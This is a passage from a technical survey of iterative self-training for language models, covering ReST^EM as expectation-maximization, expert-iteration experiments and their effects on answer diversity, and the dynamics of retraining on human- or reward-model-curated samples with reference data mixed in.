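*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) adapted ReST to math and programming problems with checkable answers. The rewards are 0 or 1, so every threshold between them gives the same filter. Repeating the Improve step with higher thresholds would therefore be pointless, and ReST^EM has only one Improve step per round. It also leaves out human-written solutions.

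The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, which Dayan and Hinton had connected to reinforcement learning. Here the hidden variable is the response itself. Imagine knowing only that the model answered a problem correctly, without seeing how. The probability of this observation is the model's success rate, Z(θ) = Σ πθ(y)f(y), and training tries to raise log Z(θ). Singh and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to derive a lower bound. For any distribution q over correct responses,

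log Z(θ) ≥ Σ q(y) log( πθ(y)/q(y) ).

Each round then has two steps:

- E-step: With the model fixed at π_n, choose the q that makes the two sides equal. This is π_n(y)f(y)/Z, the probability of each response given that the model succeeded.
- M-step: With q fixed, train the model to maximize Σ q(y) log πθ(y), which is ordinary fine-tuning on responses drawn from q.

The first step reweights the samples, and the second refits the model. The developer never has to calculate q. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains that sampling from the model and discarding wrong answers is standard rejection sampling from q.

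If the model could match any distribution, expectation-maximization would finish after one round, because the exact M-step would raise the success rate to 1 and log Z to its maximum of 0. Further rounds can help only because the M-step is inexact. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2025) carries over the guarantee from reward-weighted regression. With an exact E-step, average reward can't fall unless the M-step's objective does.

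This objective doesn't determine how a model should divide its probability among correct answers. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that the average gradient over correct responses equals the gradient of log Z. Any model that always answers correctly maximizes log Z, whether it produces one solution or a hundred. Exact rounds preserve the base model's division because each one starts from the previous distribution. But if imperfect training changes the division, the objective doesn't favor restoring it.

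### How much each problem counts

The logarithm affects how training divides its effort among problems. If p is the success rate on one problem, then

log p = −Σ (1−p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The chance that k attempts all fail is (1−p)^k, so raising log p is the same as raising a sum of pass@k over all k, weighted by 1/k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this identity to argue that ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes p itself, optimizes only the first term. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/p, and this factor is eight times as large for a problem with a 10% success rate as for one with an 80% success rate.

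A developer gets this weighting only by averaging over the correct responses to each problem separately. Pooling all correct responses gives each problem influence in proportion to p, which cancels the factor 1/p. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a bias toward easier questions in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues address the imbalance during data collection by choosing the number of samples for each prompt based on its acceptance rate and gradient size. They report that this made RAFT converge two to four times faster.

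ReST^EM uses a simpler remedy, keeping at most 10 correct solutions per problem. With 32 samples per problem, a problem with an 80% success rate then contributes about three times as many solutions as one with a 10% success rate, instead of eight times as many. Singh and colleagues say the cap ensures diversity in the training data, but this is mainly diversity across problems. If the ten solutions are chosen at random, the cap doesn't change the target distribution for any single problem, but it leaves fewer samples to learn it from.

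### What restarting from the base model anchors

In every round of ReST^EM, the latest model generates the responses, but fine-tuning restarts from the base model's weights, which is meant to limit overfitting to the training task. ReST instead continues fine-tuning from the latest weights.

With an exact refit, the starting weights make no difference, because the target depends only on the sampling model and the filter. If the latest model has stopped using a valid method, its samples won't contain that method, and restarting from the base weights won't put it back in the data. Restarting also wouldn't prevent graded rewards from compounding under exact refits, since each round's samples would still come from a model already shifted toward high reward. Tying the target to the base model requires sampling from the base model or adding a penalty for moving away from it.

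Restarting from the base model matters because fine-tuning is incomplete in practice. Restarting keeps behavior that the new data doesn't address, such as answers to unrelated prompts, closer to the base model and stops side effects from accumulating over rounds.

Restarting each refit from the base weights can also limit compounding. Suppose a developer uses exponential weights, and each refit covers 80% of the distance in log-probability between its starting model and its target. The coefficient on the reward grows by 0.8/β every round if training continues from the latest weights, but approaches 4/β if training restarts from the base weights. Real refits won't be this regular, but whenever they fall short of their target, restarting keeps the model closer to the base.

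However, restarting from the base weights makes Xu's condition harder to meet. When training continues from the previous model, any improvement in the M-step's objective is enough. A model trained from the base weights first has to match the previous model on that objective, and a short training run may not achieve this.

Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on PaLM 2-S\*, a coding model. Scores on the training task were similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark it hadn't trained on. This supports the idea that restarting protects other abilities. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) also suggests that starting from the base checkpoint lets a model learn reasoning without being constrained by patterns from earlier training.

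Developers still use this pattern. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, describes how the developers sampled from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and filtered the samples down to about a million reasoning examples. They then retrained from the clean pre-training checkpoint on these examples and began a second stage of reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

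### The PaLM 2 experiments

Singh and colleagues tested ReST^EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, which are long obsolete, but the comparisons between training methods are still useful. For training, they used 7,500 competition math problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, they sampled 32 responses per math problem or 64 per programming problem, at a temperature of 0.7.

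On MATH, the largest model, PaLM 2-L, reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem, and therefore the same total number of samples as three rounds, reached 40.3%. With unlimited data and exact refits, the three rounds and the single round would have been equivalent.

A better model needs fewer attempts to solve hard problems, so repetition may help, as with exponential weights. This matters because the models found correct solutions to only about 5,000 of the 7,500 problems.

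The 1.6-point advantage is modest, though, and may partly reflect chance. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000. They say this may reflect variance between training runs, which they couldn't measure because repeating the experiment was too expensive.

On APPS, most of the improvement came in the first round, and further rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small training set. The guarantee from expectation-maximization covers only the training problems, so the lower scores are consistent with it. With ideal training, filtering by correctness would change nothing after the first round, so the later gains on MATH and losses on APPS both depend on how real training departs from the ideal.

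Singh and colleagues also found that training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones, even with the same 5,000 or so questions and one solution to each. They suggest that the model's own solutions are closer to what it would already write. This is consistent with the theory, in which restricting a model to its own correct answers gives a KL divergence of −log Z from the original model, or only 0.9 nats if the model is right 40% of the time. A human solution can be far less probable under the model.

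Checking only final answers lets some faulty reasoning through. STaR, an earlier self-training method, gives the model the correct answer to each problem it failed and prompts it to justify that answer. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that this substantially increased the number of solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. Repeating the same filter doesn't remove these errors. If one in ten accepted solutions is unsound, and each round of training reproduces the distribution of accepted solutions exactly, the share stays at one in ten.

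### Does repetition have to narrow a model?

The proof shows that exact rounds with a fixed correctness filter can continue forever without removing any correct answer. It leaves out several causes of narrowing in real training, including small samples and low sampling temperatures, so experiments are needed to measure how much variety survives in practice.

The best evidence from Singh and colleagues is pass@k, the chance of solving a problem in at least one of k attempts. After ReST^EM, PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested, usually with the largest advantage at k = 1. If the gain in single-attempt accuracy had come from abandoning methods needed for hard problems, the base model could have overtaken the trained one at large k.

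Results from majority voting support the same conclusion. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples gave the trained model 48.82% on MATH, compared with 44.02% for the base model. Voting also beat the 41.9% that the model scored after three rounds of training using only its single most likely answer, so its samples still differed in useful ways.

These results are evidence against the claim that repeated self-training must reduce the range of problems a model can solve. They are weaker evidence about variety among correct answers, which pass@k doesn't measure. Majority voting requires only variation in final answers, much of which can come from mistakes.

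The comparison also covers all the rounds together, so pass@k could have risen sharply in the first round and then declined somewhat while staying above the base model's score.

Sampling temperature further complicates the pass@k comparison. Singh and colleagues measured pass@k at a temperature of 1.0 but sampled the training responses at 0.7. Fine-tuning on those responses teaches the model to produce less random text even at 1.0. Some of its advantage may therefore come from avoiding random errors that the base model would also have avoided at a lower temperature. Choosing the best temperature for each model at each k would have been a fairer test.

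In a much longer run, Yi and colleagues trained a small generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images and then retrained it on its own outputs for 40 rounds. Without a filter, the images degraded severely and lost variety. When a fixed verifier filtered the outputs, the images became sharper and looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. This is some evidence that filtering can prevent the collapse caused by retraining without a filter, but good-looking samples don't show that every style of digit remained as common as before.

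Later work on language models is less encouraging. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that the variety of both correct and incorrect answers fell consistently over rounds of self-training.

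## Expert iteration on reasoning problems: what happened to variety

Expert iteration means training a model to imitate answers better than the ones it usually gives. Several groups have measured how it affects the variety of a model's answers in math, programming and formal proofs, and their results range from steady gains to clear losses.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, using the board game Hex. The expert was a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. A neural network learned to imitate the search's choices and then guided the next search, which made the search stronger and gave the network better moves to imitate. Standard deep reinforcement learning relies on the network both to discover good plans and to generalize them. Splitting these jobs between the search and the network worked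 better than REINFORCE. The final agent, which started with no knowledge of the game, defeated MoHex 1.0, then the most recent publicly available Olympiad champion.

With language models, the expert is usually the model itself plus a verifier, as in ReST^EM. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) also applies the name "expert iteration" to RAFT and ReST. Some theorem provers still use tree search. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs one step at a time in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and trains on the proofs that the search completes.

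The choice of expert affects the target distribution. A correctness filter can only reweight responses that the model already gives, so the target is the base model's distribution with wrong answers removed. A tree search can assemble a proof from steps that the model would almost never combine in a single attempt, and no simple formula describes the resulting distribution.

### Grade-school math with Llama 2

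Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on two sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. In each round they sampled 96 solutions per training problem at a temperature of 1.0, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and restarted fine-tuning from the pretrained weights. Accuracy leveled off after two rounds if the first samples came from a model already trained on human solutions, and after four or five if they came from a model given only two examples in its prompt.

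The experiments used two measures of variety. Exact diversity treats two solutions as different if their text differs at all, while trace diversity compares only the sequence of calculations, so rewording doesn't count. Both measures rose over the first two rounds for both model sizes. Trace diversity then leveled off and in some cases fell slightly. The 13-billion-parameter model's exact diversity kept rising, and after four rounds nearly every solution it wrote had unique wording. The extra variety in the later rounds was therefore in the phrasing.

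Entropy also rose and then fell in the four-answer example, but the cause there was graded rewards, whose effects compound, unlike those of a correctness filter. The early rise with Llama 2 may be partly mechanical, because the prompted models got at most 6% of problems right with their single most likely answer and so had few correct solutions that could differ from one another. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that the later decline comes from overfitting, since accuracy was still rising slowly while variety fell.

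Pass@96 also improved for the smaller model on GSM8K, from 72% after fine-tuning on human solutions to 80% after two rounds of expert iteration, while the accuracy of the most likely answer rose from 41% to 48%. However, fine-tuning on human solutions for two passes over the data instead of four gave a pass@96 of 76%, because the extra passes had lowered it by repeating the same few solutions. Compared with this fairer baseline, the gain in pass@96 is half as large. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that expert iteration found little that a lightly fine-tuned model couldn't also find in 96 attempts.

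### When the model grades itself

In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), now-obsolete Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters solved GSM8K problems, reasoned about whether each of their own solutions was correct, and then trained on the ones they had accepted. The accepted solutions were at first more accurate than the full set, but this advantage shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. When the models graded by giving a probability that the answer was correct, without reasoning first, the advantage vanished after one round.

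Song and colleagues suggest that lost variety may cause this saturation. But with a perfectly consistent grader, saturation would happen anyway, because exact filtering has its whole effect in the first round.

The pass@k results are better evidence of narrowing. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large, and the same happened on the harder MATH problems. To find out why, Song and colleagues replaced the self-grading with the true answers, and the decline at large k disappeared. They then used the 72-billion-parameter model as the grader, which is better than self-grading but still makes mistakes, and the decline came back.

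A made-up example shows how grading errors can raise pass@1 and lower pass@16 at the same time. Suppose a model faces two problems and gives only one right and one wrong answer to each:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 50% | 20% |
| Grader accepts the right answer | 90% | 60% |
| Grader accepts the wrong answer | 50% | 80% |
| Right after three exact rounds | 85% | 10% |

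The grader is useful on the first problem, but on the second it makes the same error as the model. Average pass@1 rises from 35% to 47%, because the gain on the first problem outweighs the loss on the second. Average pass@16 falls from 99% to 90%, because the model was already almost certain to solve the first problem in 16 attempts and is no longer almost certain to solve the second.

The experiment with true answers shows that repeated filtering doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Pass@k doesn't measure how varied the correct solutions are, so the experiment doesn't show whether they stayed varied.

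### Competing formats in models trained from scratch

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. It included math solutions in three recognizable formats: Python functions, code between special tags, and ordinary prose. This made it easy to track each format's share during later training on GSM8K.

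With PPO, the smaller model switched almost entirely to Python functions within one pass over the problems. Its accuracy rose most during the switch, but its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. Larger models usually settled on prose. PPO didn't always favor the most accurate format. After pretraining with more tagged code, it settled on tagged code even though the Python solutions had been more accurate at the start.

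For expert iteration, Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and restarted training from the base model each round. The smaller models shifted only modestly toward Python functions after three rounds. Larger models shifted by a similarly modest amount after two rounds, mostly toward prose.

Exact filtering predicts a mild shift. Suppose a quarter of a model's solutions use a format that is right 40% of the time, and the rest use one that is right 20% of the time. Filtering raises the first format's share from 25% to 40%, and further exact rounds leave it there. PPO's near-total switch to one format is a much larger shift than removing wrong answers requires.

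Zhao and colleagues attribute the slower shift to restarting from the base model, but they present this as a hypothesis and didn't test a version without restarts. The slower shift could also reflect expert iteration's smaller gain in accuracy. Starting from one base model, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%. A model that has changed less overall will usually have lost less variety too, so a fair test would compare the two methods at equal accuracy.

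Besides slower learning, a stronger KL penalty may also help keep several formats. When Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller model using PPO with a stronger penalty, some prose solutions survived. Pass@1 ended at about the same level as with the weaker penalty, and pass@64 didn't fall.

### One attempt or the best of 32

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs. In each round, the model generated four shorter versions of each of about 145,000 proofs. The researchers kept the shortest valid version of each proof and used it for training if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. The next round continued from the latest weights, with the shortened proofs as inputs.

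This procedure is closer to RAFT than to a correctness filter, because it ranks valid proofs by length. If the inputs stayed the same, three exact rounds of best-of-4 would match one round of best-of-64. But the model receives a different, shorter proof as input each round, so the rounds don't compound in the same way.

Gu and colleagues also trained the second-round model with a version of GRPO. The table shows the average reduction in proof length on two benchmarks, for a single attempt and for the best of 32 attempts.

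| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| One round | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Two rounds | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then GRPO | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Expert iteration improved the results in every column in every round. On PutnamBench, which has much longer proofs, the benefit of 32 attempts instead of one even grew slightly, from 16.6 points to 18.1. GRPO more than doubled the single-attempt result there but lowered the best-of-32 result by 3.6 points, so the model's attempts had become much more alike in how far they shortened a proof.

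Less variety doesn't always make the best attempt worse. Gu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on the benchmark proofs, an advantage the other models lacked. On miniF2F, the resulting model shortened proofs by 72.5% with one attempt and 73.4% with 32. The extra attempts added only 0.9 percentage points, but 73.4% was still the best result of all.

The best-of-32 score depends on how much the lengths of valid proofs vary. It is a poor measure of whether the proofs use different ideas, because a model could produce 32 versions of one argument with different amounts of padding.

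### Measurements from 2026

Recent experiments don't settle whether expert iteration reduces variety, partly because many still report only accuracy. *Better, Faster* (2026) compared self-training methods on Qwen2.5 models and found that average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 67.2% after one round of ReST^EM and to 69.0% after two. STaR gained less and had stopped improving by the third round. These accuracy figures don't show whether the solutions became more alike. Li and colleagues improved both pass@1 and pass@32 with OptProver, but their training also included learning from preferences between proof steps, so the final scores don't isolate the effect of expert iteration.

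Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning on the shortest correct solution out of eight. Each run made one pass over the problems, and they repeated each run three times. In every run, filtering raised token entropy, the entropy of the final answers and the number of different answers per problem, while GRPO lowered all three.

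Some of that new variety was undesirable. The filtered model's pass@1 on GSM8K was one to two points lower than before training, and a model that makes more mistakes also gives more different answers. Rath and colleagues therefore compared only correct solutions and counted how many of their three-word sequences were unique. The score was 0.51 for filtering and 0.44 for GRPO, and the difference remained after they cut all solutions to the same length. Filtering therefore left more varied wording than GRPO did, but this comparison doesn't show that it made correct solutions more varied than they were before training.

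The selection rule may explain why entropy rose. The shortest of several correct solutions is often atypical, so training on it moves probability away from the model's most likely wording. Keeping a random correct solution might have had a different effect.

The two methods had indistinguishable pass@8 and pass@32 scores on GSM8K, even though the other measures had moved in opposite directions. On the hardest MATH problems, which neither model had trained on, filtering lowered the chance of success by about 3 to 3.5 points at one, two and four attempts. A rise in entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can solve a wider range of problems.

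*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) compares several ways of producing samples for a single round of filtering, using programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved in at most 2 of 64 attempts. The standard method samples independent answers to the same prompt. In the alternatives, the model first writes several approaches, as a list or a tree of decisions, then solves the problem once with each. The training data leave out the instruction to use a particular approach, so the model learns to produce the different solutions from the original prompt. The table shows results on the benchmark that supplied the training problems.

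| Training samples | Per problem | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| Independent | 4 | 4.9% | 19.8% |
| Independent | 64 | 6.3% | 21.5% |
| Independent, temperature 1.5 | 64 | 7.4% | 23.0% |
| Tree of approaches | 4 | 14.1% | 30.5% |
| List of approaches | 4 | 14.3% | 30.2% |
| List of approaches, only wrong solutions kept | 4 | 12.5% | 29.1% |

Training on independent samples raised pass@8 but hardly changed pass@64, even with 16 times as many samples, which suggests a small sharpening with slight narrowing at most. Asking for different approaches improved both measures by a lot, even when Gurung and colleagues kept only the solutions that failed. On these problems, the mix of approaches in the training data mattered more than whether the solutions were correct.

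The theory helps explain the difference. Filtering independent samples preserves the relative frequencies of correct answers, so rare strategies stay rare. Listing approaches first changes the sampling distribution, making those strategies common before filtering.

### Fresh samples, restarts and duplicates

Self-training reduced variety less often in these experiments than its name might suggest. The clearest drop in pass@k over several rounds occurred when graders made mistakes, and it disappeared when Song and colleagues used the true answers. Havrilla and colleagues and Gu and colleagues found that expert iteration with a reliable verifier improved the best of many attempts, and the model trained with ReST^EM also had a higher pass@k than its base model. Rath and colleagues and Gurung and colleagues found losses of only a few points after filtering.

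There is much less evidence about variety among correct solutions. Havrilla and colleagues found that the variety of calculations stopped growing after two rounds, whereas *Progress or Regress?* found a steady decline. These are too few measurements to call either pattern typical.

The good results may come from using fresh samples in each round. Havrilla and colleagues favor this explanation, noting that repeated training on a fixed set of human solutions raised accuracy but lowered both pass@96 and the number of different solutions. *HexIt* (2026) tested this more directly on the task of dividing solid shapes into six-sided blocks. In a control run, the model trained for four more rounds on the solutions from the first round, with the same amount of training as in the main run. Its validation score didn't change, so the main run's improvement must have come from new solutions.

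But that experiment measured performance, not variety, and it covers one training run on a task very different from text. The results of Gurung and colleagues also show that fresh samples help only if they contain something new. A model that strongly prefers one approach will mostly repeat it, no matter how often the developer samples.

Restarting from the base model is a weaker explanation. Havrilla and colleagues restarted in every round and say this was crucial for the best performance, and Zhao and colleagues saw little narrowing with restarts. But Gu and colleagues never restarted, and their best-of-32 results improved in all three rounds. Restarting therefore can't be necessary for keeping useful variety, though it may still help. Testing this would require counting the different correct solutions after each round in two runs that differ only in whether they restart, and none of these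 studies makes that comparison.

Removing duplicates may matter more than either explanation suggests. Havrilla et al. and Zhao et al. both removed them, but neither group isolated the effect. Keeping one copy of each solution makes the shares of correct answers more equal, as the molecule filter of Anil et al. does. With 96 samples from the four-answer example, C and D would have almost exactly equal weight in the training data.

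Duplicates were common in these short GSM8K solutions. One of the Llama 2 models that Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned on human solutions produced an average of 3.7 different correct solutions in 96 attempts at a training problem. Since it solved about a third of the test problems in one attempt, most of its correct samples were probably repeats. With duplicates removed, a solution that appeared once had as much influence as one that appeared 30 times. Havrilla and colleagues also describe adding each round's solutions to those from earlier rounds, so a solution that the model found once stayed in the training data even if the model never wrote it again.

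## Retraining on samples that people or reward models pick

Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four pictures for each prompt and lets them enlarge one. At least one public dataset contains only these enlarged pictures, and later models may train on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining on pictures that users chose is a form of reward-weighted training, even though whoever trains the next model never sees a reward or the rejected pictures.

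In this version of the loop, the current model π_n produces K responses, a person or reward model picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's reward, and the next model trains on the picks. A response that scores one point above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. RAFT always picks the best of the K responses, whereas this method sometimes picks a worse one.

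### One round of choosing

Suppose y is one of the K responses and y_2, …, y_K are the others. The probability that the first response is y and wins is π_n(y) times its average chance of beating the rest. Since y could equally well have come second, third or last, we multiply by K. An exact refit therefore gives

π_{n+1}(y) = π_n(y) · E[ K·e^{r(y)} / ( e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y_2)} + … + e^{r(y_K)} ) ],

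where the average is over K − 1 other draws from π_n. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by K, the denominator becomes the average of e^r over the pool. As K grows, this approaches the model's own average, and the update becomes

π_{n+1}(y) = π_n(y) · e^{r(y)} / E_n[e^r].

This is exponential weighting at β = 1, so by the β/n rule, n rounds give the same distribution as KL-regularized training from the base model with β = 1/n. Users who keep picking their favorites are in effect fine-tuning the model with a KL penalty that weakens every round.

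For the four answers, one exact round gives:

| Pool size K | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.342 | 0.228 | 0.076 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 2.14 |
| Unlimited | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.132 | 2.35 |

Always keeping the best of four would give an average of 2.53, which the random chooser can't reach in one round with any pool size. A larger pool makes best-of-K more selective without limit, but it only brings the random chooser closer to exp(r) weighting. Once the chooser is close to that weighting, only larger differences in reward make it more selective.

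A small pool also limits how fast a response's probability can grow. The fraction inside the average is always below K, so the probability grows by less than a factor of K per round. A reply that starts with a probability of 10^−60, which is plausible for a paragraph of text, needs at least 100 exact rounds at K = 4 to become the model's usual answer.

### Where the loop ends

Write w for e^r and w\* for its highest value among the base model's responses. If a pool has weights w_1, …, w_K, the average weight of the pick is Σw²/Σw. This is higher than the pool's plain average by

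Σ (w_i − w_j)² / (K·Σw),

where the top sum runs over all pairs. The gain is therefore larger when the responses differ more. Averaging over pools, and using the fact that Σw is at most K·w\*, we get the main inequality of Ferbach and colleagues:

E_{n+1}[w] ≥ E_n[w] + ((K−1)/K) · Var_n(w)/w\*.

The guarantee is conservative. For the four-answer model at K = 2, the guaranteed first-round gain in the average of w is 1.07, and the actual gain is 2.00. The average of r rises too, because the growth factor is larger for responses with higher rewards.

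The average of w can never exceed w\*, so the gains have a finite sum. The variances therefore have a finite sum too, so they must shrink to zero. They can rise first, as in the same example, where the first round raises the variance from 43 to 52 because it moves probability from the common bad answer toward the rare good ones.

Zero variance means that the remaining responses all have the same reward, but not necessarily the highest one. Ferbach and colleagues rule out a lower level by showing that the share of responses near the top never falls. If the base model gives the top level any probability, the loop converges to the base model restricted to that level and rescaled. For the four answers, the limit is C at 75% and D at 25%.

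As with reward-weighted regression, diversity survives only among responses that tie exactly for the highest reward. C and D keep their 3:1 ratio because a response's growth factor depends only on its reward. Ferbach and colleagues say that the model will "lose diversity and collapse to the highest reward samples", but how much diversity it loses depends on how many responses tie for the top. Every correct answer ties under a verifier, while a learned reward model may give its highest reward to only one response.

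Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that if some responses score just below the top, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can move the limit to a completely different set of responses. For instance, if D's reward rises from 3 to 3.001, D ends up with all the probability instead of a quarter.

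Such a tiny gap again acts very slowly. Even with an unlimited pool, D takes about 1,100 rounds to catch up with C. Over the handful of rounds a developer might run, the danger comes from moderate differences unrelated to quality. A gap of 0.3 points multiplies the odds by up to 20 in ten rounds.

### Mixing in reference data

A developer can stop the loop from compounding by adding reference data, either real examples or samples from the base model, in every round. If α is the reference share of the training data, the update becomes

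π_{n+1}(y) = α·π_ref(y) + (1−α)·π_n(y)·H_n(y),

where H_n is the growth factor from before. The first term immediately sets a floor. Whatever the chooser prefers, each response keeps at least α times its reference probability, so no style or answer can disappear. This holds for any α above zero and any K.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two further bounds for a loop that starts from the reference distribution. The first concerns reward. After any number of rounds, the average of w exceeds its reference value by at least

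α²(1−α) · ((K−1)/K) · Var_ref(w)/w\*.

The second limits how far the model can move. Suppose no response has yet grown to more than c times its reference probability. After the next round, its ratio is at most α + (1−α)·K·c, which is again at most c if c = α/(1 − K(1−α)). The KL divergence from the reference therefore never exceeds

log( α / (1 − K(1−α)) ).

The bound holds only if α, the fraction of reference data, is above (K−1)/K, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, more than three quarters of the data must be reference data, and at 80% the bound is log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

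Zhao, Fu and Pham show that under the same condition the model converges to a single limit, and each round multiplies its distance from that limit by at most K(1−α). The limit is also stable under small changes to the rewards. At K = 2 and α = 0.75, changing every reward by up to 0.001 can move at most 0.025% of the limit's probability.

The required share rises toward 100% as K grows. With an unlimited pool, however, they prove convergence for any α above zero, provided the base model gives the top reward level some probability. This suggests that the strict requirement comes from the method of proof, though they leave the question open.

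With an unlimited pool, the limit has a formula:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · α / ( 1 − (1−α)·e^{r(y)}/c ),

where c is the average of e^r under π itself. With the base model as the reference, the four answers settle at:

| Reference share α | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.672 | 0.224 | 2.84 | 0.91 |
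| 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.213 | 0.380 | 0.127 | 2.23 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.465 | 0.297 | 0.179 | 0.060 | 1.77 | 1.19 |

Even 10% reference data keeps all four answers, though it lowers reward by 0.16 points. Much of the variety it preserves comes from A and B, the worse answers. Reference data also preserves the base model's 3:1 ratio of C to D, which is the same in every row.

### Gaussians, airplanes and classifier confidence

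Ferbach and colleagues first trained a small diffusion model on points from eight Gaussian clusters. The reward fell with distance from the center of one cluster, and in each round they kept the winners of 5,000 pairwise comparisons for training. After five rounds, the model had collapsed to the favored cluster. When half of the training data was real, the model still generated points from the other clusters, and the favored one became denser.

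They had given all points within a radius of 1 the same reward to keep the model from collapsing to a single point. A developer with a learned reward model could do something similar by rounding or capping its scores, which would turn near-ties into exact ties.

The larger experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 picked from them. When the reward was five times a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. This reward gives a clear airplane up to e^5, or about 148, times the weight of a clear picture of anything else. With exact refits and an unlimited pool, airplanes would go from 10% to 94% of the pictures in a single round.

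A second reward, more relevant to ordinary use, was 15 times the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, so it favored clear pictures and no class in particular. The class shares still became steadily more unequal, and three separate runs gave similar results. Some classes are easier to recognize, and at this scale one percentage point of extra confidence multiplies a picture's odds by up to 1.16 per round, or 4.5 over ten rounds. Individual pictures scored higher on precision, a measure of realism, and Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the overall quality score to the unequal classes.

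With two thirds real data, the class shares stayed roughly even while the reward rose and then leveled off. The floor partly explains this, since it keeps each class at 6.7% or more under exact training. The KL bound probably doesn't apply, because it would require more than 95% real data if each pick came from its own group of 20 pictures.

### When choosers disagree

People's reward functions differ, and whether their disagreement preserves variety depends on its form. Zhao, Fu and Pham add random noise to each candidate's score separately. With a large pool, this only replaces e^r with its average over the noise, and the loop still converges to the responses with the highest average. If opinions vary more about some responses than others, the divisive ones get the same kind of bonus that noisy scores get under exponential weights.

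Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, instead let each chooser apply one consistent taste to the whole pool. If a share q of choosers has reward r1 and the rest have r2, the update for large pools is

π_{n+1}(y) = π_n(y) · [ q·e^{r1(y)}/E_n[e^{r1}] + (1−q)·e^{r2(y)}/E_n[e^{r2}] ].

Each group has its own denominator, which falls when the responses that group likes become rare, so those responses get a larger boost. Falahati and colleagues prove that if the two groups' preferences differ enough, both sets of favorites persist, with shares close to q and 1 − q.

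If 70% of choosers prefer response X to response Y by 3 points and the other 30% prefer Y by 3 points, the update's fixed point gives X 72% of the probability and Y 28%. With a gap of 1 point, X gets 93%, and below about 0.85 points, Y disappears. Averaging the two groups' rewards first, as a single reward model would tend to do, gives X all the probability at any gap. So a developer who wants to preserve minority tastes should let individual people or separate reward models make the picks.

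The order of choosing also matters. *The Alignment Game* (2025) describes a loop in which a model's owner picks first and the public then picks from the retrained model's outputs. If the next round used only the final picks, the two exponential weights would multiply, which is the same as adding the rewards, and the protection would be lost.

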